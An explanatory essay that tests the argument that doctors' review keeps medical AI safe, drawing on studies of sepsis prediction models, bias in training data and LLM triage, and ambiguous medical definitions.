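# Doctors as a check on medical AI: biased data, ambiguous concepts and the interpretation of outputs

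## The argument that a doctor's judgement makes medical AI safe

Medical AI is software trained on data from past patients or on medical texts. It gives a doctor information about a patient, such as how likely she is to become seriously ill, what a scan may show, or which diseases would fit her symptoms. The software is sometimes wrong, but hospitals, professional bodies and regulators commonly argue that it is safe because a doctor reads its output and overrules any errors. This argument depends on several claims about machines, medical concepts and doctors, most of which researchers can test.

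In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 71 comes to an emergency department with a cough and tiredness. The hospital uses the Epic Sepsis Model, a program in Epic Systems' electronic health record software. Every 15 minutes it gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Her score is 11, below the hospital's alert threshold of 14, so no alert appears. The doctor still suspects sepsis because the patient's daughter has mentioned that her mother has been confused since the morning, which nobody has entered in the record. Waiting is risky. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics,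 so the low score does no harm.

The case could easily have turned out differently. The doctor might not have met the daughter, or might have seen the 11 and felt reassured. A dozen other people might have been waiting. The suspicion might also have been wrong, as most suspicions about patients with such low scores would be.

### What the systems show a doctor

An output is whatever the system shows the doctor. The sepsis score, for example, is a number that the doctor has to interpret. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 on Epic's scale does not mean a 60% risk. At their hospitals, no cut-off picked out a group in which more than half the patients had sepsis.

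Other systems put a mark or a grade on an image. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The doctor can at least look at the same image as the tool. The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for prostate scans in which radiologists confirm, change or reject the automated assessment, partly based on patient information that is not given to the algorithm.

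A third kind of output is a ranked list of possible diagnoses. These lists now often come from a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers in text, and they may come with a full written second opinion. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, built a test of such opinions from 300 published cases with known diagnoses. They scored the diagnosis and also whether the opinion stuck to the facts of the case, whether its reasoning was coherent, and whether the proposed treatment was sound and safe. An opinion can name the right disease and still recommend a harmful next step, which a doctor who checks only the top diagnosis may miss.

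Finally, some outputs are plain text, such as the visit notes that "ambient scribes" write after listening to a consultation. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) reports a trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had come across hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or have no support in the source. Some notes contained medications and drug allergies that nobody had discussed. The clinician who was in the room can catch such errors by remembering the consultation, which a colleague who opens the record a month later can't do.

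### How a model learns, and what counts as a right answer

Dutta and colleagues trained the second version of the Epic model for Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. They used supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the answers, called labels, attached to its training examples. Their data came from about 250,000 hospital visits in the first five months of 2023. Each visit had a set of inputs (age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and so on) and a label of sepsis or no sepsis. The training procedure builds a small decision tree that sorts patients by their inputs, measures how far the tree's predictions are from the labels, adds another tree to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. The finished collection of trees turns any new patient's inputs into a score.

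Image systems learn in the same general way, often from scans that radiologists have labelled by hand. An LLM starts by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text, so the text supplies the answers. All of these models learn about disease only from patterns in their training data, the past cases or texts they were given. Funer and Wiesing (2024) write in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* that patients and characteristics missing from the data "simply do not exist for the AI".

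A computer rule, not a doctor, decided which patients in those 250,000 visits had sepsis. The rule followed an international definition called Sepsis-3. Roughly, a patient counts as septic if staff took a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics at about the same time, and the patient's organ function worsened by a set amount around then. The same definition can be used to test a model as well as to train it. In testing, it is the reference standard, the answer that testers treat as correct.

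Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used Sepsis-3 in this way to test the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They acknowledge that the rule agrees imperfectly with doctors' manual reviews of the records and leaves out anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics. If everyone overlooks a patient's sepsis, she is therefore counted as not having it, and her low score is counted as correct.

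Sensitivity and specificity measure a test against a reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system does not flag. Wong and colleagues fixed sensitivity at 60% and found a specificity between 83% and 96%, depending on the health system. Reaching that sensitivity required a cut-off of 14 in one place and 37 in another, so the same score meant different things in different hospitals. At the University of Michigan, the cut-off was 14 and about 4% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. The results there work out as follows for every 1,000 patients.

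| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 14 | 25 | 163 | 188 |
| Score stayed below 14 | 16 | 796 | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

The woman with the score of 11 is one of the 16, but the doctor knows only which row she is in, not which column. Since 98% of the patients in the lower row do not have sepsis, the doctor needs some reason to think she is among the other 2% before disregarding her low score. In the upper row, about seven in eight alerts are false.

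### Advice, action and the extent of use

All this assumes that the system advises and a person decides, which need not be the case. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements. A hospital can test a model silently, recording outputs that no clinician sees. It can put a human "in the loop" to review each output before anything happens. It can put a human "on the loop", so that the system acts first and staff check some of its actions afterwards. Or it can automate the task and have the system escalate only the cases that meet set criteria. In a Utah programme, AI models already refill prescriptions. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (2026) discusses a mixed design, a prostate-scan system that rules out cancer in some men by itself and sends uncertain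 scans to a radiologist.

Professional bodies prefer to keep a human in the loop. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a licensed physician to review, and keep "final authority over", all AI outputs before they affect care, though it accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks for which humans remain accountable. Taken literally, the rule would require a physician to review every score from the sepsis model, which at Michigan produced a median of 93 per patient. In practice a doctor gets only the alerts, and a falsely low score such as the 11 doesn't trigger one.

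Doctors now commonly use these tools, at least in the United States. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 doctors answered in January and February 2026, 72% used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. Most of the reported use is for tasks other than diagnosis: 39% had AI summarise research and standards of care, 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

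However, a survey of what doctors choose to use is a poor guide to the use of scores that a hospital switches on for everyone. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, which performed worse than the second at all four health systems in the test.

### The safeguard argument in five premises

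Supporters and critics of the belief that doctors make medical AI safe do not usually set out the argument for it step by step. *The 5R's of large language model-assisted diagnosis* (2026), a guide for hospital doctors, calls an effective human in the loop the best way to ensure patient safety. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) questions this belief. The argument that a doctor's interpretation keeps wrong AI outputs from harming patients, called the safeguard argument here, needs five premises.

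1. Some outputs are wrong for a particular patient because of the training data, or because the medical concept behind the output is ambiguous.
2. The doctor has information or understanding that the system lacks.
3. With its help, the doctor notices when an output is wrong.
4. The doctor rejects the wrong outputs and keeps the right ones.
5. The doctor has the time and the freedom to do so.

Premise 1 describes the danger, and the other four describe the remedy. Whether they hold varies from case to case, and the remedy requires all four to hold at once. For example, a doctor who knows about the confusion but never connects it with the score satisfies only premise 2.

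Evidence for premise 1 comes from tracing errors to their source. Researchers can trace errors to training data by comparing accuracy between groups of patients and looking for a cause in how hospitals gathered or labelled the cases. They can trace errors to concepts by changing the definition and seeing how the errors change. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions of sepsis to 198,494 visits. They found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under one based on a federal quality measure, so many patients whom the model "missed" under one definition did not have sepsis under another. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* raised a similar objection to the first version of the model, that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone.

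Equal accuracy across groups, or errors that come from something other than biased training data or unclear concepts, would be evidence against the premise. There is a little of both for the sepsis model. Wong and colleagues found no marked difference in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what the groups' differing rates of sepsis would explain. They also report that the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is back, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases fell into that gap.

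*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (2026) points to clinicians' experience and their awareness of the situation around the patient as knowledge that the system lacks. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, says more cautiously that the provider "presumably knows the patient". Knowledge missing from the record supports premise 2 only if it points towards the right answer in the cases that the system gets wrong. Shared errors, which are cases that both the unaided doctor and the AI get wrong, count against the premise.

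A model can also have an advantage over doctors. When the Epic model correctly flagged sepsis, its alert came before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis), by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the health system. But the alert may have prompted some of those orders, so the interval does not show what the doctors would have noticed by themselves.

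To test whether doctors notice errors, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong without the doctors knowing. The usual experiment mixes wrong outputs with right ones and measures the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the doctors reject. If doctors accept the errors about as readily as the correct outputs, premise 3 fails. One reason they might do so is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. Records from everyday practice are harder to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues observe that when a clinician changes very little in an AI draft, either the draft was good or the clinician did not look closely.

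A doctor who rejects every output has a perfect catch rate. Dismissing all 188 alerts in the Michigan example would reject 163 false alarms, but also the correct alerts for 25 patients with sepsis. Testing premise 4 therefore also requires the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the doctor rejects. If the premise holds, doctor and system together should be right more often than the system alone. A doctor's disagreement with the system is weak evidence that the system is wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and the human reviewers turned out to be human mistakes.

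Premise 5 concerns the workplace more than the doctor. Funer and Wiesing hold that doctors need information about the system, the competence to use it and "voluntariness", a real possibility of acting on their own medical judgement. They worry that short staffing could leave too little opportunity for review even where the rules require it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two colleagues, which has an overlapping list of requirements: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene.

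Some of this can be counted. At the cut-offs that Wong and colleagues used, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Doctors' freedom to overrule the system is harder to measure, because they may be entitled to do so even when it makes more work and risk for them. The endocrinologist who disagrees with the thyroid tool has to document the decision, justify not doing a biopsy, reassure the patient, and accept the risk of liability if the nodule proves to be cancer. A hospital could test how much these burdens matter by giving doctors comparable cases with and without the extra paperwork, or with more and less time, and seeing whether the number of wrong outputs they reject changes.

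## Bias in training data and what a doctor can see of it

Training-data bias is a systematic error in outputs for some patients that comes from how people gathered or labelled the training data. Random errors scatter evenly above and below the right answer, so over a thousand similar patients they largely cancel out in the average. But if a model's scores for the women among those patients are too low on average, adding more cases only makes the shortfall clearer. LLMs also add random error, because they can answer the same question differently the second time. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) repeatedly put identical questions about patients in pain to four LLMs. The decision about a strong opioid changed in 2% to 18% of pairs of answers, depending on the model and on how the case described the patient.

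A doctor's own prejudice is distinct from bias in the data, though it can get into the data. Young and Matthews cite research in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. If records of such judgements become training data, every hospital that installs the model gets the same error. When a single doctor is prejudiced, colleagues have a chance to notice because their judgements differ. A doctor who shares the prejudice in the data will find nothing odd in the model's output.

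### From the data to the output

The simplest problem with training data is that some patients are missing from them. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues, 2023) cites work on low- and middle-income countries, where uneven services and low insurance coverage leave some groups with few records for a model to learn from. In dermatology, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) assembled photographs of skin disease on light and dark skin, with biopsy results for each, and found that existing AI models did worse on dark skin. Further training on the new photographs closed the gap, which is good evidence that missing data had caused it. However, the dermatologists in the study also did worse on dark skin, which counts against premise 2 for the same patients on whom the models were weak.

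Complete data can still be biased if an instrument is less accurate for some people. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through a finger. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples from the same patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed a dangerously low level (below 88%) in about 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from White patients. A model that uses the oximeter reading as an input will underestimate how ill some Black patients are, and so will a doctor who relies on the same reading.

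A model can also learn one country's habits as if they were correct medicine. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment, relied on data from American health care. *Co-designing diagnosis* (Kudina and de Boer, 2021) reports that it favoured prescribing practices that were normal in the United States but did not match those in countries such as Taiwan. An oncologist in Taiwan had a fair chance of noticing this, because the advice differed from what she would have prescribed, but an American oncologist, whose habits matched the data, was much less likely to notice.

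A model can also perform worse at a hospital unlike the one that supplied its data. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that models trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. A model could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's X-rays than in another's, so recognising the source helped to predict the label, but it didn't help with X-rays from elsewhere. Alert thresholds set at one hospital also tend to work poorly at others, as the differing cut-offs for the Epic sepsis model showed.

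LLMs learn from text, and medical text contains stereotypes of patients. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote patient cases, men made up 901 of 1,000 patients with heart failure and 878 of 1,000 with high blood pressure. In reality, about half of patients with each condition are men. GPT-4 over-represented men in 93% of the 15 conditions tested. GPT-4o, a later model, did so in 73%, and by a smaller margin.

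### Cost as a proxy for medical need

The best-documented way for bias to enter training data is through a proxy label, which is easy to record and stands in for what people really mean. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped an American academic hospital choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating treatment. By industry estimates at the time, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

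The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It was meant to predict who would need care the following year. Insurance data do not record need, so the developers used the patient's total medical costs as the label. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from their records and considered whether to enrol them.

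The algorithm was fair as a predictor of cost. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and found that patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at any given score, Black patients were sicker, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the threshold for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

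The two findings are consistent because Black patients generated an average of $1,801 a year less in spending than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' illness. The paper suggests several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' behaviour. If the hospital had replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, the Black share of those selected automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

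To test whether the label caused the bias, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients with the highest scores were Black. The share was 21.0% when the label was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. All three models performed reasonably well by the usual measures, so a developer who looked only at those measures would have had little reason to choose one over another. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%.

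The study is also one of the few to measure what doctors did about a real bias. The next table compares the patients who enrolled with those four other rules would have chosen.

| How the programme chooses the same number of patients | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
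| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% |

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, because their test found no significant difference between the doctors' 19.2% and the 18.3% expected from random choice (p = 0.83). Other factors, such as which practice a patient attended, also affected enrolment, so the figures do not isolate the doctors' judgement. But the doctors had information about their patients' illnesses, and a rule that used such information to pick the sickest patients at each score would have changed the result far more.

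Doctors could easily have missed the error. If a Black patient with five chronic illnesses has a score in the top 3%, that score seems correct. The error is in the lower score of another, equally sick patient, and the doctor has no particular reason to compare the two.

### Sex, race and income in the advice of LLMs

LLMs make that comparison possible, because a researcher can submit the same case twice and change only the description of the patient. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, as Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black,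 homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as having high incomes.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports a similar test of ten LLMs, which found the same tendency. The odds that the models recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for the control group, and 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients.

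Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran 500 emergency cases through GPT-5 and found it no less biased than GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening every time, while GPT-4o recommended it 41% to 73% of the time for comparable groups.

The largest gap in the 2026 research comes from Qi Han Wong's *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), which tested three models on a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. These symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. The table shows how often the models sent the patient to an emergency room, in 30 runs for each combination of age and sex.

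| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 65 | Woman, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 100% | 100% |

Qi Han Wong attributes the gap to the diagnosis. For young women, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure in the skull without a tumour, which is five to nine times as common in women and which doctors usually manage outside hospital. For young men, the models still considered a tumour. If Wong is right, the models learned correctly who gets the disease but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because the condition can cause permanent blindness and, like a tumour, needs urgent investigation.

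The numbers support this explanation only in part. GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed the condition in 67% of the young women and 53% of the young men, a much smaller difference than in its referrals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed it in most women of 38 and still sent every one of them to the emergency room. The study also has no clinicians' verdicts for comparison, and many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment called for an urgent one. Still, a doctor who saw only the answer for the young woman would read a reasonable diagnosis with sensible reasons, and could not tell from it that the model would have sent a young man with the same symptoms to hospital.

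Differences are smaller but still substantial in real emergency cases. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used records from a Boston hospital to build more than 9,000 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They asked five LLMs to give each case an urgency level from 1 to 5. The level changed within 9.9% of pairs for the most consistent model and 43.8% for the least consistent. The models also differed in which gender they disadvantaged. Nemotron-3-Super, the least consistent, disadvantaged men slightly more often than women, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man.

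Part of this is easy to fix in some models. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and gender from the cases, Gemini-3-Flash's rate of changed answers fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as when the same question was repeated, and the model still agreed with the human triage levels almost as well. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that agreement in all five models and increased the rate of changed answers in four.

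Other recent tests found no such bias. The pain study by Young and Matthews covered 17 models and varied the patient's race and sex, which were either stated outright or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons across the whole study. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, nearly all the differences in pain ratings were smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that held up within a single model favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same reference patient, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. In an earlier test with the same type of case, however, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had treated groups differently.

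OpenAI's consumer tool ChatGPT Health made serious errors with no detectable pattern by race or gender. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that the tool assigned too little urgency to 52% of true emergencies.

The tests suggest that bias in newer LLMs depends heavily on the task. A possible reason is that race does not affect how much pain a fracture causes, so developers can train a model to disregard it. Sex does affect which disease a patient is likely to have, so a model that ignored it entirely would diagnose less accurately. This explanation is a conjecture, because the tests also differ in their cases, models and questions. Most of the 2026 measurements come from smaller, cheaper models, which Qi Han Wong considers the most likely to end up in triage products.

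### How many cases it takes to see a bias

A doctor judges one patient at a time, but a bias is a property of many. Suppose that a model has a sensitivity of 90% in one group of patients and 75% in another. It misses one in ten people with the disease in the first group and one in four in the second, which is a serious difference. A researcher planning to detect it would normally ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm if it does not. The number of people with the disease that the study needs in each group is then

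$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two sensitivities and $\bar{p}$ is their average. With 0.90 and 0.75 the answer is about 100. If 5% of patients have the disease, the researcher needs about 2,000 patients from each group, and must find out who among them really had it. A gap of 90% against 85% would take nearly 700 people with the disease per group, or some 14,000 patients.

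A doctor who sees 200 patients from each group will meet about ten with the disease in each. On average, the model will miss one of the ten in the first group and two or three in the second. But with numbers this small, there is about a 27% chance that the model will miss no more people in the second group than in the first, in which case even a doctor who kept a perfect tally would see no sign of the problem.

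No doctor has a complete count of a model's errors. A patient whom the model missed may go home and later go to a different hospital. Doctors are also less likely to order tests for patients with low scores, and those tests would reveal the scores that were wrong. The record of errors is therefore least complete for patients whose risk the model underestimates.

Researchers face the same limit. In their first study, Young and Matthews collected 2,880 answers on only six clinical cases and could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Repeating the same six questions does not make up for having so few cases. With 50 cases, most of the differences they could not rule out were smaller than ten points.

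A doctor can check an LLM for gender bias by asking again with "man" in place of "woman", which is impossible with a real patient. For the 25-year-old with the headache, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have given the man the more urgent advice about nine times in ten. With Gemini-3-Flash in the Boston cases, the answer would have stayed the same almost nine times in ten, and the doctor might have wrongly concluded that the model was unbiased. A change in a single pair can also be noise, so the check is useful only for very large biases or with many repetitions.

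### What shows at the bedside

A doctor can see some problems in a single case. A normal oxygen reading in a patient who is struggling to breathe should make a doctor doubt the reading and any score that depends on it. A doctor can also distrust a tool trained on adults when the patient is a child, or a recommendation for a drug that nobody in the country uses for that cancer. In these cases the doctor can check the output against something independent of it, as premise 2 requires.

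To spot a patient the system is unsuited to, a doctor also needs to know whom the training data covered, which developers may not disclose. Kudina and de Boer argue that some bias is useful in diagnosis, but they also point out that opacity makes harmful bias harder to detect. They suggest that doctors who notice a bias in a system's suggestions can weigh its relevance to the case and compare it with their colleagues' experience. This advice is reasonable for visible kinds of bias, but it helps only after someone has noticed the bias.

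Doctors may also be able to spot bias in an LLM's written explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a model given demographic details may add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle, sensitivity to pain or willingness to take medication, even if its final answer stays the same. A doctor who knows that the patient takes every tablet can delete a sentence that suggests otherwise, but one who has just met the patient may copy the assumption into the notes. Experiments on catching errors can test whether doctors notice when a model is deliberately biased.

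By contrast, individual outputs look normal when a model is more sensitive for one group than another, has a threshold that suits one group better or was trained on a badly chosen proxy label. Finding these problems takes an audit, which systematically compares many outputs across groups. The auditor then has to work out what causes any difference. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models that read chest X-rays. Within hospitals, 116 of them had significantly different false positive rates (the share of people without a finding whom the model flags) for patients with different types of insurance. Patients with Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65, are much more likely to be older. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, only 18 models still had a significant difference.

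Age probably explains part of the original gap, but comparing patients within age bands also made a gap harder to detect. Each band held fewer patients, so the difference expected from chance alone rose from 2.0 to 5.4 percentage points, while the typical difference fell only from 8.9 to 6.3 points. No doctor could separate the effect of age from that of chance using the X-rays on one day's list.

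An audit also does not help if it relies on the wrong label. The hospital's care programme algorithm was built to predict costs. An auditor who checked its scores against actual costs would have approved it, because Black and White patients with the same score had about the same costs.

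## Ambiguous medical concepts and uncertain correct answers

Cost was a bad label for medical need, but researchers found a better one when they looked. Developers face a harder problem when competent doctors apply the medical term itself differently. This conceptual ambiguity is the other source of error in premise 1 of the safeguard argument. It can make an output wrong for a patient, and it can also leave no agreed answer to compare the output with.

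### Four kinds of ambiguity

Some medical terms have vague boundaries. Tooth decay begins with an invisible loss of mineral and may end as a hole, and no exact point separates a sound tooth from a decayed one. In *Automatic caries detection in bitewing radiographs*, Tichý, Kunt and colleagues (2024) had eight dentists mark every patch of decay on the same 100 X-rays. The five experts among them each marked between 241 and 425 patches, and any two of these experts differed on between 76 and 228 marks.

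The study also tested an automatic detector trained on nearly 4,000 X-rays labelled by one of the five experts. The detector differed from that expert on 89 marks and from the expert who marked the most decay on 221. Its output was the same in both comparisons, so its number of "errors" depended heavily on which expert's boundary the tester used. A finer scale does not remove the problem, because each extra class records more detail but also adds a boundary that experts can disagree about. In *Feasibility of multi-class dental caries detection using deep learning–based smartphone images*, for example, dentists labelled teeth as decayed or not, then in four classes, then in five.

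Other terms have several definitions in use at once. The 1991 definition of sepsis required an infection and signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse. A 2001 revision added more signs, and Sepsis-3 replaced them in 2016 with worsening organ function. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* gives a reason for the change. Among patients with suspected infection, the inflammation criteria identified 92% of those who died within 28 days, but also 59% of those who survived. Hospitals still use the inflammation criteria, and according to NEJM Clinician, the 2026 international guidelines favour them for screening over a short version of the organ-function score, which misses more cases.

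The three sepsis definitions that Dutta and colleagues compared differ in their aims and criteria as well as in the number of cases they produce. Sepsis-3 was designed to predict which patients will do badly, while the surveillance definition counts only patients who stay on antibiotics for some time. The definitions also put the start of sepsis at different times. The Epic model's median warning time was 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3, 4.5 hours under the federal quality measure and 1.4 hours under the surveillance definition.

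Details within a single definition also matter. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* compared three ways of determining when sepsis begins under Sepsis-3. The weakest prediction method scored higher with the most favourable version than the strongest method did with the least favourable one.

A third kind of ambiguity appears when experts disagree about the same image or slide. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in bone marrow. One criterion for the diagnosis is that these cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, so the diagnosis can depend on a few doubtful cells. Gitau argues that when two blood specialists disagree about a cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written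 down.

That is sometimes true, but experts can also disagree because the image does not show enough to make a diagnosis. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found that dermatologists were less accurate on images of skin lesions that AI models had misclassified. The researchers could trace the source of the label for 254 of these images, and in 245 of them a laboratory had examined the tissue, so there was a correct answer that both the models and the doctors often missed. Such shared errors count against premise 2. But even examining tissue doesn't always settle the diagnosis. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement on the tissue diagnosis was only moderate.

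Finally, some terms both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these terms "thick", and *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* (Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández, 2022) uses "healthy" as an example. "Futile" is a harder case, because a doctor who calls a treatment futile may mean that it cannot work, that it very rarely works, or that the life it would prolong is not worth prolonging. In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues proposed calling a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 similar cases. But whether one success in 100 is worth attempting is a value judgement. A model that learns from past decisions to stop treatment also learns earlier doctors' judgements about when treatment was worth attempting.

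"Acceptable quality of life" has the same problem, since a patient and a doctor may judge the same life differently. So does "frailty" when hospitals use it to decide who gets treatment. In March 2020 NICE, which writes guidelines for the English health service, advised hospitals to assess frailty when considering intensive care for COVID-19. Within days it added that the frailty scale was unsuitable for people with stable long-term disabilities. A person with cerebral palsy may need help with dressing, which raises the score, but be no less likely to survive intensive care.

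### Definitions that change after training

A model keeps using the definition it learned after experts revise it. The Sepsis-3 definition measures organ function with the SOFA score, which dates from 1996. In October 2025 experts published a new version, SOFA-2, which adjusts urine output for body weight and gives fewer points for a low dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The Epic model at Mass General Brigham had already learned to predict sepsis as defined using the old score.

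In *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the original and updated SOFA scores to 74,615 intensive-care patients with suspected infection. Switching to SOFA-2 added 5,103 people to the sepsis group and removed 2,646, while about 90% of patients kept the same status. Among patients who had sepsis under only one version, 8% to 9% died in intensive care, compared with 16% of those who had it under both and 7% of those who had it under neither. Their risk was intermediate, so the death rates do not show that either version classified them wrongly. Zhu and colleagues advise using both scores until experts have validated new criteria.

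The scores changed far more often than the diagnoses. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* found that the two versions of the score matched in only 24.5% of admissions on the first day in intensive care. The change could therefore affect a model that uses the score as an input, even for patients whose diagnosis stays the same.

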